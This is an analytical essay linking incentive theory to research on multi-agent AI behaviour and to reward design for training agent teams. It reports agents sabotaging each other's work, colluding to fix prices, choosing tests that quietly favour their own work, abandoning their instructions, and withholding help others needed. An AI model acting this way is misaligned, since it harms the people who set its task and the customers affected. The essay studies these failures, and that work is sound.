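where $B_1$ is the value of another unit of measured work, $B_2$ is the value of another unit of unmeasured work, and $d$ is the amount of unmeasured work that each extra unit of measured work displaces. Suppose Lin helps Zhao out of goodwill, help and sales are both worth 1 per unit, and each extra unit of selling displaces a quarter of a unit of help. The best commission is then 0.75 instead of 1.

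Holmstrom and Milgrom also warn against rewarding people for individual projects if their jobs include team work that nobody can attribute to them.

Another solution is to give one person the tasks that are easy to measure, with strong incentives, and another person the rest, for a steadier wage. The store could put Lin on commission and have Zhao train new staff and look after the stockroom. This won't work if the two kinds of task can't be split between people, as with speed and care in building.

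Holmstrom and Milgrom also note that fast-food franchisees kept at least 90% of their sales revenue, whereas managers of similar company-owned restaurants typically received no explicit incentive pay. A franchisee who neglects the restaurant reduces the value of her own business, so strong sales incentives are less dangerous. The pattern fits the theory, but franchisees and salaried managers may also be different kinds of people.

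### Should they compete or cooperate?

Fleckinger and colleagues combine many of these considerations in one model. An employer has two workers, each of whom either works or shirks and then gets a good or bad result. The employer can't fine them and wants to get both to work for as little pay as possible. The cheapest scheme pays only after the results that best indicate effort relative to how often they occur.

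For example, suppose working costs each worker 1 and raises her chance of a good month from 40% to 60%. The employer can pay her for a good month only if her colleague has a bad one (comparison), for any good month of her own (own result), or only if both have a good month (joint reward). The average pay needed to make each person work is:

| Situation | Comparison | Own result | Joint reward |
|---|---|---|---|
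| Separate luck and separate work | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| Workers tend to have good luck at the same time | 2 | 3 | 3.67 |
| One worker's good luck tends to be the other's bad luck | 4 | 3 | 2.33 |
| Each worker's effort also raises the colleague's chance from 50% to 60% | 6 | 3 | 2.25 |
| Shared luck and interlocking work together | 4 | 3 | 2.75 |

In the second and third rows, luck makes matching results either more or less common, by 16 percentage points, than if each worker's luck were independent. When luck is shared, a worker who does well while her colleague does badly has probably worked hard, so comparison is cheapest. When work interlocks, a colleague's good result is also a sign that the worker herself worked, which favours joint reward. In the last row, joint reward is cheapest despite the shared luck, but stronger shared luck could reverse that.

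If one worker's effort takes customers from the other, it is again better to base pay on a comparison of their results. Mutual monitoring and long working relationships favour joint reward, as described earlier. Fleckinger and colleagues add that pay based on a worker's own results has an advantage if she could leave and take her clients with her, because her pay must then at least match what those clients would be worth to her elsewhere.

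The figures in the table leave out sabotage, and including it would strengthen the case for joint reward. An employer who saves 1 per worker through comparison would lose overall if sabotage destroyed more than 1 per worker.

### How the schemes compare

The table below uses the worked example with two workers, except where two pairs compete. Sabotage is four times as costly as effort unless stated otherwise. The example leaves out common shocks, which would favour the tournaments, and important unmeasured tasks, which would favour a flat wage. The row with an outside candidate counts only the insiders' output and costs.

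| Scheme | Effort | Help | Sabotage | Collusion against the employer | Free riding | Surplus per worker |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flat wage | 0 | 0 | 0 | Nothing to gain | No shared reward | 0 |
| Piece rate | 1 | 0 | 0 | Nothing to gain | No | 0.5 |
| Bonus for a fixed standard | 1 | 0 | 0 | Nothing to gain | No | 0.5 |
| Tournament | 0.6 | 0 | 0.15 | Profitable | No | 0.225 |
| Tournament, sabotage nine times as costly as effort | 0.8 | 0 | 0.09 | Profitable | No | 0.356 |
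| Tournament with an outside candidate | 0.6 | 0 | 0.075 | Less profitable | No | 0.334 |
| Equal shares | 0.5 | 0.125 | 0 | None; a pact would raise output | Yes | 0.469 |
| Equal shares plus a prize of 0.6 | 0.8 | 0.05 | 0 | None; a pact would raise output | Some | 0.525 |
| Two competing pairs | 0.67 | 0.17 within pairs | 0.17 between pairs | Profitable if both pairs agree | Grows with team size | 0.333 |

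## Do AI agents sabotage, collude and free ride?

Lin wants the bonus for what it will buy, but an AI agent, here a language model that reads about a situation and chooses what to do next, has nothing to spend money on, so researchers have to give it another incentive. They can write one into the prompt, the text that tells the agent its goal or what will happen if it loses. They can add a payoff, a score that depends on what the agents do and may decide which of them stay in the experiment. Developers can also use a training reward, which adjusts the model itself so that it becomes more likely to repeat whatever earned the reward. Nearly all the experiments on rivalry among AI agents use prompts and payoffs.

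### A debate with one winner

The experiment that comes closest to a tournament is in *The Hunger Game Debate* (Ma, Ma and colleagues, 2025). Four agents, built on leading models from Google, OpenAI, xAI and Anthropic, worked on the same task for several rounds. In each round they read everything written so far, then submitted new proposals at the same time. In the competitive version, the prompt described a zero-sum game with one winner, in which the loser would get nothing and face removal from the platform. It also included an instruction to put the task first.

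The incentive was therefore only a prompt. Another language model rated each answer for boasting, inflammatory language, attacks on other agents and flattery, which together made up an over-competition score. The quality column below shows accuracy for the search questions and factuality for the other two tasks. Factuality is a rating of the answer's claims against web evidence, from 0 (false) to 1 (true).

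| Task | Version | Quality | Debates drifting off topic | Over-competition score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Search questions | Ordinary debate | 0.24 | 15% | 0.07 |
| Search questions | Competitive | 0.20 | 30% | 0.19 |
| Search questions | Competitive, fair judge | 0.10 | 0% | 0.08 |
| Research proposals | Ordinary debate | 0.28 | 25% | 0.25 |
| Research proposals | Competitive | 0.10 | 18% | 1.15 |
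| Research proposals | Competitive, fair judge | 0.21 | 5% | 0.55 |
| Persuasive essays | Ordinary debate | 0.50 | 15% | 0.27 |
| Persuasive essays | Competitive | 0.26 | 81% | 1.18 |
| Persuasive essays | Competitive, fair judge | 0.36 | 9% | 0.71 |

On the persuasive essays, the threat raised the over-competition score from 0.27 to 1.18 and cut factuality from 0.50 to 0.26. Its effects on the search questions were much smaller. Ma and colleagues suggest that tasks without a single correct answer leave agents more room to posture.

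The fair judge was another agent that commented on correctness, clarity and originality after each round. Its comments lowered the over-competition score to 0.71 on the essays and restored some of the lost factuality. But accuracy on the search questions halved, from 0.20 to 0.10. Ma and colleagues think the comments made the agents agree too soon and discouraged the guesses that hard searches require. A biased judge, which praised its favourites whatever they wrote, led mainly to flattery.

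These scores measure how the agents wrote, not whether they damaged a rival's work. An agent's proposal stayed the same regardless of what the others said about it. Boasting is closer to cheating than to sabotage, because the agent is trying to inflate its own score. An attack could lower a rival's standing with an evaluator, which would count as sabotage of measured output, but Ma and colleagues counted the attacks without measuring their effect.

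Another version, in which agents voted each round on which proposal was the worst, comes a little closer to sabotage. The votes mostly followed quality, and competitive language became less common. But as the rounds and eliminations went on, agents more often marked an opponent down to protect themselves, much as students did when they counted their rivals' envelopes.

The loss of factuality is harder to explain with tournament theory, in which a prize increases contestants' effort. The agents may have treated strong rhetoric as the way to win and neglected accuracy, as workers neglect tasks they aren't paid for. We can't tell which part of the prompt had this effect, because it introduced the single winner and the threat of removal together. The experiment also didn't vary the size of the prize. With ten agents instead of four, the score on the essays was somewhat lower, at 0.92, but the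 larger group also included different models, so this is weak evidence on whether extra rivals reduce sabotage.

### Giving up points to hold a rival back

*neuralFOMO* (Ramamoorthy, Dhorajiya and colleagues, 2025) gave models a more direct way to hurt a rival. Each of eight models chose among four options that awarded points to itself and to another model. In one version, option A gave the chooser 5 points and the other model 7, while option B gave them 4 and 2. A model maximizing its own points would choose A. Choosing B instead lowers its own score by one point and its rival's by five. After the first choice, the researchers told the model whether it was ahead or behind and let it switch. They then showed it a choice the rival had supposedly made and gave it another chance to switch.

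The models differed a good deal. Llama 4 Maverick was the most willing to give up points to lower its rival's score. In one conversation, a Qwen3 model gave up four points to do this, but only after seeing its rival make an aggressive choice, so this could be punishment rather than envy.

The study's labels need some caution. Mistral Small 3.2, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and DeepSeek-V3 all favoured option B in the version above and gave ethical reasons, but Ramamoorthy and colleagues call Mistral cooperative and suspect the other two of hiding competitive choices behind ethical language.

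The incentive was again a prompt, with hypothetical points. A model lost nothing real by giving up a point, so the game shows how models reason about relative standing but not what they would sacrifice for it. The study also had models fill in psychological questionnaires about envy. Ramamoorthy and colleagues accept that the answers may be merely socially desirable, or may describe emotions the models don't have.

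### Sabotage without a prize

Agents have sabotaged one another's work in an experiment that offered no prize. Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) describes a test of the company's Claude models. Three copies of the same model each had four hours to rewrite one shared program in a different programming language. At first, none of them knew that the others existed.

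With every model Anthropic tested, the agents soon assumed the others were obstructing them on purpose, then began to sabotage one another while protecting their own work. The outcome depended heavily on the model. Anthropic ran 120 episodes with each model and sorted them into four groups: one agent shut the others out by force, all but one gave up, all agreed to a truce, or the conflict never ended. With two older models, Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6, most episodes ended by force or didn't end. With Mythos 5, 98% ended in a truce. Opus 4.8 and the two Mythos models usually settled within two hours.

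Agents that reached a truce had often worked out that the others were following different instructions and weren't hostile. Many apologized, undid the damage and asked for a human to step in. But the 98% figure is based only on how the episodes ended, and in some of the Mythos episodes one agent won by force and later reversed what it had done. Anthropic notes that more capable models can also take forceful action more quickly.

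In several episodes with Mythos 5, the agents set up their own contest, agreeing to test how well the program ran in each language and keep the best version. The Rust agent looked for tests that would seem neutral to the others but probably favour Rust. It won, and the losers accepted the result and dropped their instructions. This was better than continued sabotage, but it left the agents to decide whose instructions to abandon.

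We can learn little about tournaments from the original conflict, because nobody had offered a reward for finishing first. Lin and Zhao can both sell well, and they are rivals only because of the bonus. But the three agents couldn't all succeed under any reward scheme, because the program couldn't be rewritten in both Rust and TypeScript, so someone has to choose the language.

The experiment shows that agents may sabotage each other without being told to compete. It also suggests that some of the sabotage began because each agent mistook the others' work for deliberate obstruction.

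### Fixing prices, with and without private messages

Anthropic's study also includes a pricing game. Three to eight agents bought the same product wholesale at 10 and resold it, each aiming to maximize its own profit. The incentive here was both a prompt and a payoff.

Economists call this kind of market Bertrand competition. Customers buy from the cheapest seller, so competition should push the price down to about 10. If four sellers all charge 14 and share the customers equally, each earns a margin of 4 on a quarter of the sales. A seller that cuts its price to 13.99 takes almost all the sales and earns nearly four times as much, at least until the others respond.

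If the others respond by cutting their prices to cost for good, undercutting them pays once and then never again. With $n$ sellers and a weight of $\delta$ on the next round, the high price holds if

$$\frac{1}{n}\cdot\frac{1}{1-\delta} \ge 1, \quad\text{or}\quad \delta \ge 1 - \frac{1}{n}.$$

This comes to 0.67 for three sellers and 0.875 for eight, so a larger group should find it harder to keep prices up.

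When the agents had a private channel, they began to collude almost at once. In the first round, one argued that a price war "just burns everyone's margin", and by the third round they had agreed on minimum prices. When Anthropic removed every direct way to communicate, the agents still matched one another's prices to the penny by watching a public list.

Matching prices don't prove collusion, because competing sellers of the same product also end up at the same price, close to cost. How far the prices stayed above 10 is the better test. Still, the result suggests that keeping agents from talking may not be enough to stop them from colluding. A public price list lets sellers check on each other, as a pact requires. The victims also differ from those in a workplace. When Lin and Zhao take it easy, they cheat the store that set their reward, whereas the pricing agents followed their instructions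 and customers paid the higher prices.

Copies of one model may need less of an agreement to coordinate than people do, because they tend to make the same choice in the same situation, but this can also hurt them. In a repeated prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each player gains by betraying the other but both do better if neither does, Anthropic's agents could communicate and settled on the same strategy. They then all betrayed one another at the same moment, and their total reward collapsed. A market with models from several companies might behave less uniformly.

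### Help that costs the helper nothing

Under a piece rate, Lin loses nothing by telling Zhao about the stockroom. In *More Capable, Less Cooperative?*, Yadav, Black and Sourbut (2026) put AI agents in nearly the same position. Ten copies of a model played 20 rounds. Each agent always had two tasks, and each task required four pieces of information, most of which other agents held at the start. An agent could ask for a piece, send one or submit a finished task. There was no penalty for sending a piece, and the sender kept its own copy.

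Each agent's payoff came only from the tasks it submitted, so sending information to other agents did not change its payoff. But every agent's prompt included instructions to cooperate and maximize the whole group's revenue. A simple program that asked for everything it needed and sent everything it was asked for completed 204 tasks, which serves as the best possible result.

A low score could mean that agents refused to help or that they were bad at the game. To tell these apart, Yadav and colleagues automated one side of the exchange at a time. When the system made all the requests, agents mainly had to decide whether to send what others needed. When the system sent every requested piece, agents only had to ask for the right ones and submit their tasks. The table shows tasks completed as a percentage of the best possible result.

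| Model | Normal play | System makes the requests | System does the sending |
|---|---|---|---|
| o3 | 17% | 15% | 95% |
| o3-mini | 50% | 17% | 92% |
| GPT-5-mini | 39% | 19% | 95% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 46% | 71% | 76% |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 6% | 30% | 14% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 31% | 86% | 26% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 65% | 91% | 80% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 79% | 99% | 89% |

OpenAI's o3 could play the game, since it reached 95% when the information arrived automatically, but it did badly when it had to send information itself. Yadav and colleagues conclude that o3, o3-mini and GPT-5-mini withheld information even though they gained nothing by doing so.

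The case is strongest for o3 because its private reasoning also supports it. o3 wrote about withholding information or using it as leverage in 39% of its notes to itself, while Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4 never did in theirs. One o3 agent called a piece of information "a great bargaining chip", although the game had no market. Yadav and colleagues point out that such notes may justify a choice rather than cause it.

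The evidence that o3-mini was unwilling to help is weaker. In normal play it answered 95% of the requests it received and completed half the possible tasks. It completed only 17% when the system made the requests automatically, but a model that was simply unwilling to help shouldn't do so much better in normal play. The automated version asks every listed holder for every missing piece in every round, so it may partly measure how well a model handles a large number of messages.

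Yadav and colleagues then tried three remedies. In the first, the sender earned a $1,000 bonus for each piece, a tenth of a task's value. In the second, the instructions gave agents the best policy, which was to ask for what they needed, send what others asked for, and submit at once. In the third, the other agents' earnings were hidden. The table shows how much each remedy changed the number of tasks completed.

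| Model | Bonus for sending | Explicit instructions | Hidden progress |
|---|---|---|---|
| o3 | +191% | +83% | +22% |
| o3-mini | +20% | +25% | +29% |
| GPT-5-mini | +75% | +99% | +49% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | +47% | +78% | +26% |
| GPT-4.1-mini | +20% | +64% | +114% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | +10% | +21% | +4% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | −5% | +6% | −15% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | +1% | +2% | +1% |

The bonus raised o3's performance from 17% to about 49% of the best possible result. The bonus is larger than it looks, because a task needs four pieces and the bonuses on it can add up to $4,000. Explicit instructions cost nothing and worked better than the bonus for every model except o3. This suggests that some agents hadn't realized the group goal required them to share unconditionally, though they may also follow specific instructions more reliably than general goals.

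Hiding progress helped several models and hurt Claude Sonnet 4. The largest gain was for GPT-4.1-mini, from 6% to about 12%. Less rivalry could explain the gains, which would fit the French experiment in which people sabotaged others for rank alone. But the same change also removed public messages and the agents' memory of their own earlier reasoning, which could also explain the gains.

General ability and performance were almost uncorrelated across the eight models, too small a sample to rule out a moderate link in either direction. The results therefore don't support the title's suggestion that more capable models cooperate less.

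Agents can also fail to share information when they have no reason to hold it back. In another of Anthropic's experiments, groups of four agents chose between two options, such as two candidates for a job. The facts they all knew favoured the wrong option, and individual agents held the facts that should have changed the decision. Groups of Mythos 5 agents chose correctly about 85% of the time, compared with 17% to 36% for the other models' groups. A single agent with all the facts was nearly always right. An observer who saw only that the agents hadn't shared information could easily mistake this for rivalry.

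### Free riding in larger groups

Willis, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Collective Behaviour of Hundreds of LLM Agents*, tested whether agents contribute when they share the benefit. They asked three small models, Claude Haiku 4.5, Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite and GPT-5.4 Mini, to describe a strategy for a game and then turn it into code. Some prompts asked for a selfish strategy and others for a collective one. The programs played one another for 20 rounds, so the models made no decisions during play.

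In the public goods game, each player either keeps one unit or contributes it. The contributions are doubled and divided equally among all players. If everyone contributes, each player gets 2 per round instead of 1. But a player who contributes a unit gets back only 0.5 of it in a group of four, and about 0.03 in a group of 64. Similarly, a worker's share of her own output shrinks as her team grows.

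The prompt made a large difference. Across all the situations Willis and colleagues tested in this game, selfish strategies contributed 8% to 14% of the time, depending on the model, and collective ones 39% to 68%.

Willis and colleagues then added a payoff that could change which prompts people used. They simulated 512 users, each with a model and either a selfish or a collective prompt. Users compared their earnings with those of others and tended to copy whoever had done better. After 2,000 rounds of copying, the populations looked like this:

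| Game | Group size | Users with a collective prompt | Welfare, from 0% (worst) to 100% (best) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public goods | 4 | 40% | 65% |
| Public goods | 64 | 11% | 4% |
| Avoiding a shared disaster | 4 | 18% | 57% |
| Avoiding a shared disaster | 64 | 9% | 23% |
| Using a resource that regrows | 4 | 56% | 91% |
| Using a resource that regrows | 64 | 19% | 15% |

In a small group, several collective players sometimes end up together by chance. They earn a lot, and others copy them. A group of 64 nearly always contains many selfish players, who earn more than the collective players in the same group.

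Large groups of only collective strategies didn't always do well either. In the game with a regrowing resource, groups of 64 that used only Gemini's collective strategies reached just half the possible welfare. In the disaster game, half the players have to contribute and further contributions are wasted. Collective strategies often contributed too much, so groups that mixed both kinds of strategy did best.

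The programs were anonymous and couldn't communicate, and each saw only how many players had cooperated in the previous round. These conditions remove most of what seems to have kept human teams working, such as colleagues who can see who is slacking. The results also depend on how strongly users chase higher earnings, although larger groups had a greater risk of bad outcomes under the alternatives Willis and colleagues tried.

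Anthropic saw a similar failure among agents that could act freely. Its agents had to get jobs through a system with limited capacity and had no other means of coordinating. They flooded it with requests. In one run, the system received 2.4 million requests and accepted 117 jobs.

### Does a rival team make agents cooperate?

Tonini and Galke (2025), in *Super-additive Cooperation in Language Model Agents*, tested this with three small models playing repeated prisoner's dilemmas for points. The prompt set the goal. Each player got 3 points if both cooperated and 1 if both defected. If only one defected, that player got 5 and the other got nothing.

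In the first version, six agents all played one another, each for its own score. In the second, they formed two teams of three, played only against the other team and aimed for the highest team score. In the third, they played both teammates and opponents and aimed for a high score for themselves and their team. The agents cooperated at these rates:

| Model | Own score | Team score, opponents only | Both scores, everyone |
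|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 14B | 22% | 23% | 32% |
| Phi-4 reasoning | 21% | 13% | 43% |
| Cogito 14B | 50% | 59% | 55% |

Tonini and Galke conclude that combining repeated meetings with a rival team made Qwen3 and Phi-4 more cooperative. The third model, Cogito, didn't follow this pattern and also understood the game less well.

The scoring offers a simpler explanation. When two teammates play each other, cooperating always raises their team's score, because it increases their combined points from 5 to 6 if the partner cooperates and from 2 to 5 if the partner defects. The third version was the only one in which agents who cared about the team's score could play their teammates, and most of the extra cooperation took place within teams.

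Qwen3 and Phi-4 also cooperated more in the first round, when they didn't know whom they were facing. But in the third version a stranger was a teammate in two matches out of five, which also gave them a reason to cooperate. The experiment had no version in which teammates shared a score without facing a rival team, so it can't show that the rivalry itself increased cooperation.

### From prompts to training

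Each experiment described so far tested how an existing model acts when it is told about an incentive, without training the model further. A model trained under that incentive could act quite differently.

Experiments that only describe a reward in a prompt may overstate how much AI agents sabotage, collude and free ride. A language model is trained on a vast amount of human writing, so when it is told that only one contestant will survive, it may imitate how people behave in such stories. These experiments may also miss some bad behavior, because trial and error in training can produce ways of winning that a model wouldn't generate from one sentence about a prize.

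Models already differ widely. The same instructions led to truces 98% of the time with one Claude model and mostly to unresolved or forced endings with others. Given the same request to cooperate, o3 completed 17% of the possible tasks and Gemini 2.5 Pro completed 79%. How developers built and trained these models evidently matters at least as much as the prompt. A test of one model is therefore weak evidence about its successor, and the models in the debate and in the study of free help date from 2025 or earlier.

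*LLM Evolution in a Simple Simulated Market* (Pilgrim, Krupenye and colleagues, 2026) shows how rewards can change behaviour even when no agent knows about them. Twenty copies of Claude Sonnet 4.6, which differed only in their prompts, solved arithmetic problems for 25 rounds. Agents that ran out of money dropped out, and their replacements received altered copies of prompts from the five most profitable agents. The agents never learned the payment rule or how well they had done.

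Accuracy rose from 37% to 94% in a market that fined wrong answers, and fell from 37% to 10% in one that charged for every token (a small unit of text) a model produced. The second market didn't pay for wrong answers, but shorter answers saved money and were less accurate. When agents dropped out at random, accuracy went from 38% to 67%, though that change could be chance. Rewriting the prompts may therefore explain part of the rise in the first market, but it can't explain the fall in the second.

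This was selection among prompts, not training, and the agents had no way to harm one another. But it makes a calm, cooperative prompt less reassuring. If agents that undermine their rivals do better, a developer who keeps copying the successful ones could end up with saboteurs even if no prompt mentioned a contest.

The nearest evidence on training itself comes from El and Zou (2025), cited by Pilgrim and colleagues, which found more harmful behaviour in models after additional training to win an audience's approval in a competitive setting. This does not show whether training on rank would also make agents damage each other's work. A direct test would train identical agents under rank, individual and shared rewards, then give them all the same chance to spoil another agent's work.

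## Which reward structures for AI agents avoid each failure?

A developer who trains agents can set their reward directly instead of describing an incentive in a prompt. Suppose Lin and Zhao in the worked example are now AI agents. They can work, help and sabotage as before, and each agent's training reward includes a deduction for any effort, help or sabotage it uses. The deduction represents the cost of running the agents. Without it, an agent couldn't learn from the reward when more effort stops being worthwhile.

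The table applies the model's formulas to six rewards. The figures were calculated for this comparison, not measured in trained agents, and they assume that training finds the behaviour with the highest average reward.

| Reward, before charges | Effort | Help (+) or sabotage (−) | Surplus per agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Own output | 1 | 0 | 0.5 |
| Bonus for the winner, with a spread of 2 | 1 | −0.25 | 0.125 |
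| Own output minus the other agent's | 1 | −0.25 | 0.125 |
| Half of the group's output | 0.5 | +0.125 | 0.469 |
| The whole group's output (undivided shared reward) | 1 | +0.25 | 0.625 |
| Difference reward | 1 | +0.25 | 0.625 |

Subtracting the other agent's output from an agent's reward does as much damage here as a winner's bonus, because cutting the other's output by one unit raises the reward as much as producing one more unit. An agent rewarded only for the other's losses would stop working. If both agents had that reward, the surplus would be −0.375.

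Developers sometimes set one agent against another to find the second agent's weaknesses. *Robust and Diverse Multi-Agent Learning via Rational Policy Gradient* (2025) explains that the attacking agent may ruin the game for both. Nothing the other agent tries can then do well, so it learns nothing.

An agent rewarded only for its own output has no reason to harm the other on purpose, but also no reason to avoid harming it as a side effect. If a shortcut saves Lin 0.1 in effort and lowers Zhao's output by 0.3, Lin still gains by taking it. *Aggregate in the Advantage, Not the Ratio* (2026) reports a similar problem in simulations where an agent's action harmed only the agents after it. Training on each agent's own reward was badly biased in that case, but nearly unbiased when agents bore some of the harm themselves.

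### Why agents can share a score without dividing it

When the store splits its takings, it can give Lin more only by giving Zhao less. A training reward is just a number, so a developer can give every agent the whole group's score without anyone having to fund it. A firm that paid its workers this way would need a budget breaker to cover the gap between pay and output. If ten agents each receive the whole score, each still chooses effort of 1 and help of 0.25, whereas dividing the score among them would cut effort to 0.1 and the surplus to 0.119.

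Wolpert and Tumer (1999), in *An Introduction to Collective Intelligence*, write that the designer of a group of learning programs controls their whole "psychology", and so doesn't need auctions and similar devices that get people to reveal what they want. Designers have less control over language models, which come with habits from earlier training. But the models that withheld free help in the experiment by Yadav and colleagues weren't working under an undivided reward, because helping didn't raise their own payoffs.

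The undivided reward in the table allows one form of collusion. Each unit of output counts twice, once for each agent, so two agents that coordinated would gain by working too hard. If both doubled their effort and help, each agent's reward after charges would rise from 1.875 to 2.5, while the surplus fell to zero. The developer can prevent this by charging every agent for the whole group's costs. An agent acting alone behaves as before, because it can't change the other's costs. But each agent's reward now equals the total surplus, so the agents can't raise their rewards by colluding unless they also raise the surplus.

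### Everyone's luck in one score

A shared score makes it hard to tell how much each agent contributed, which researchers call the credit assignment problem. In the worked example, luck gives each agent's own output a variance of 1/3. Under a shared reward, every agent's reward has the full variance of the total output, which is $n/3$ for $n$ agents.

Suppose training compares two ways of working, one of which produces 0.1 more than the other. Estimating that gap with a standard error of 0.05 takes about 270 trials of each if the agent is scored on its own output, and about 2,700 if it is scored on the output of a team of ten. Dividing the team's score by ten wouldn't help, because that would shrink the effect of the agent's work along with the noise.

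An idle agent gets undeserved credit when its teammates are lucky and undeserved blame when they are unlucky. Over enough runs the two cancel, so this noise doesn't favour idleness on average. But training has a limited number of runs, and an agent that happened to be idle in the lucky ones can learn to do little.

### Subtracting what would have happened anyway

A difference reward tries to remove this noise. Write $G(z_i, z_{-i})$ for the group's score when agent $i$ does $z_i$ and the others do $z_{-i}$. The agent's reward is

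$$D_i = G(z_i, z_{-i}) - G(0, z_{-i}),$$

where 0 means that it contributes nothing. If the agent switches from $z_i$ to $z_i'$, the second term stays the same, so

$$D_i(z_i') - D_i(z_i) = G(z_i', z_{-i}) - G(z_i, z_{-i}).$$

One option is to reward each agent with the group's score minus what that score would have been without the agent. Anything the agent does to raise its own reward then raises the group's score by the same amount. Wolpert, Wheeler and Tumer (1999) named this the "wonderful life" reward in *Collective Intelligence for Control of Distributed Dynamical Systems*, after the film in which a man sees the world as it would have been without him. *Improving Search Algorithms by Using Intelligent Coordinates* notes that the same argument works for any subtracted term that the agent can't affect.

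In the worked example, Lin's difference reward is her effort plus the help she gives Zhao, as long as the two terms being subtracted use the same luck. Everyone's luck then cancels, including her own.

The developer has to know what Zhao would have produced without Lin. If the developer only removes Lin's own output from the total, the remainder still includes what Zhao produced with Lin's help. Subtracting that remainder from the total would credit Lin with only her own output, so she would have no reason to help Zhao, and the surplus would fall back to 0.5. A store manager can't observe what Zhao would have sold alone, but a developer can often run the system again without Lin.

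But a re-run that draws new luck can add noise, because the difference then contains the luck of two runs instead of one. The table shows the effect for ten agents, along with a reward that is half the agent's own output and half the group's.

| Reward for each of ten agents | Surplus per agent | Variance from luck |
|---|---|---|
| Own output | 0.5 | 0.33 |
| Whole group's output | 0.625 | 3.33 |
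| Half own output, half the group's | 0.594 | 1.08 |
| Difference reward, same luck in both runs | 0.625 | 0 |
| Difference reward, one re-run with new luck | 0.625 | 6.67 |

The half-and-half reward gives up about 5% of the surplus and removes two thirds of the noise in the whole group's score. *Stronger-MAS* (2025) trains language models with a similar mixture, adding rewards for each agent's role to a team reward. A re-run with new luck can still help when tasks vary a lot in difficulty, because both runs face the same task and its difficulty cancels out. Averaging several re-runs also reduces the added noise.

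Wolpert and colleagues tested three rewards on a crowding problem. Each week, 168 simple learning programs chose one of seven nights to visit a bar. A night was worth most with six visitors, and its value fell as more came. With so many programs, the best plan was to put six on each of six nights and the other 132 on the seventh.

When all seven nights counted equally, agents that received the whole group's score took 6,500 weeks to find the best plan. Agents with the difference reward found it more than 30 times faster. When only one night had any value, agents with the group's score took 1,250 weeks, about five times as long as agents with the difference reward.

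The third reward divided each night's value among its visitors, and results got worse over time. The agents spread out evenly, with about 24 on each night. At that attendance, each visitor receives about 0.018 but lowers the night's value by about 0.058. Dividing the value therefore rewards agents for doing harm, which is worse than the dilution in the worked example. The difference reward penalizes them for that harm, and an agent can calculate this reward knowing only how many visitors came on its own night.

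Designers can also subtract the average result across all the actions the agent could have taken, rather than the result if it does nothing. *Collectives for the Optimal Combination of Imperfect Objects* finds that, under certain approximations, this version is the easiest to learn from, though it is harder to calculate. It may also suit language models better, because when teammates expect a message, a different message is a more natural comparison than no message.

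### Idle agents in language-model teams

*Unlocking the Power of Multi-Agent LLM for Reasoning* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2025) reports idle agents in a system where one agent planned and monitored the work and another carried it out. Both received the same score for the final answer, applied equally to every turn.

As training went on, the second agent often left its turns blank or copied the planner. The researchers hid a step from the model and measured how much its prediction of the next step changed. By this measure, the second agent's influence fell almost to zero. On MATH500, a set of 500 maths problems, the trained pair scored 74.4%, compared with 75.0% before training. Across seven maths tests, the pair averaged 52.0%, while a single agent trained alone averaged 55.1%.

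Zhang and colleagues trace the idleness mainly to a formula that divided each run's credit by its number of turns, rather than to shared luck. Each turn got half the credit in a correct two-turn run but only a quarter in a correct four-turn run. Training therefore favoured short runs, and runs with an idle agent tended to be short. When the answer is wrong, the same formula should penalize short runs more heavily, not less as the paper claims, so the bias may be weaker than the paper suggests.

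Removing the division reduced the problem but didn't end it. The full remedy also credited steps that influenced later ones and taught the second agent to discard bad work and restart. Together, these changes raised the average to 58.4%. Influence is an imperfect measure of contribution, because a misleading step can also change what comes next.

In *Counterfactual Credit Policy Optimization for Multi-Agent Collaboration*, Li, Tian and colleagues (2026) tried a difference reward on a similar pair of agents, a Thinker that reasons and a Solver that answers. The Thinker's credit was the pair's result minus the result when the Solver worked alone, so the Thinker got no credit if the Solver would have succeeded without it.

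The difference reward beat the shared reward in 13 of 18 comparisons under one training method, including all four on MATH500, where the gains were between 1.0 and 2.2 percentage points. In one of the other comparisons, accuracy fell from 57.5% to 45%. The difference reward also needed extra runs and checks, and the same amount of computation might have improved results under the shared reward too. It applied only to the Thinker, because removing the Solver would leave no answer to score.

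The paper's second method brings back some rivalry. Each agent rates itself and its partner, and the ratings determine how they split a small bonus or penalty. An agent that expects the answer to be correct can gain by overrating itself and underrating its partner, much like the students who undercounted their rivals' envelopes. The method limits the damage by giving the correctness of the final answer much more weight than the ratings.

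A more exact approach is to value one message at a time. In *The Trace Is the State*, Chen, Sun and colleagues (2026) return to the point where an agent wrote a message, replace that message with another the agent might have written, and let the team finish from there. They repeat this several times and compare the average results.

With four continuations of each message, the method's rankings correlated at 0.69 with rankings based on 16. Two separate rankings based on 16 continuations correlated at only 0.73, so there was little room to do better. A model trained to predict the value of each message reached 0.29. A two-agent team trained with the method scored 8.3 percentage points higher on MATH500 than one trained with the better of two alternatives.

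Chen and colleagues also point out that removing an agent altogether changes what every later agent reads, so the result measures the value of the agent's presence rather than the value of a particular message. This error is the same for every message the agent could have written at that point. It therefore doesn't change which message looks best, but it distorts comparisons between agents.

The noise in their estimates doesn't depend directly on the number of agents, but it does depend on how much the final result varies, which would still grow with the team in the worked example. A fixed budget of re-runs also has to cover more messages in a longer run. The method is exact only if the record includes everything that affects what happens next. For example, if an agent has changed a live website, going back to an earlier message doesn't undo the change.

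These experiments used small teams and short tasks. In *Reinforcement Learning for LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems through Orchestration Traces*, a survey of this research, Zhang (2026) argues that a shared reward provides less information about each decision as the number of decisions grows. Most academic systems in the survey were trained on runs of about 100 decisions or fewer, while one company reports runs of about 4,000 steps with up to 300 agents. Zhang offers the argument as a rule of thumb, not a measured result. If it is right, small experiments make credit assignment look easier than it will be in practice.

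### Scoring attempts against their group

A common way to train language models looks like a tournament. In group relative policy optimization, a model makes several attempts at the same task, and training reinforces the attempts that do better than average. *Dr. MAS* (2026) gives the formula as

$$A_i = \frac{R_i - \mu}{\sigma},$$

where $R_i$ is an attempt's score and $\mu$ and $\sigma$ are the mean and standard deviation of the group's scores. With only two attempts, this always gives 1 to the better one and −1 to the worse one, whatever the margin. That is a tournament with a prize spread of 2.

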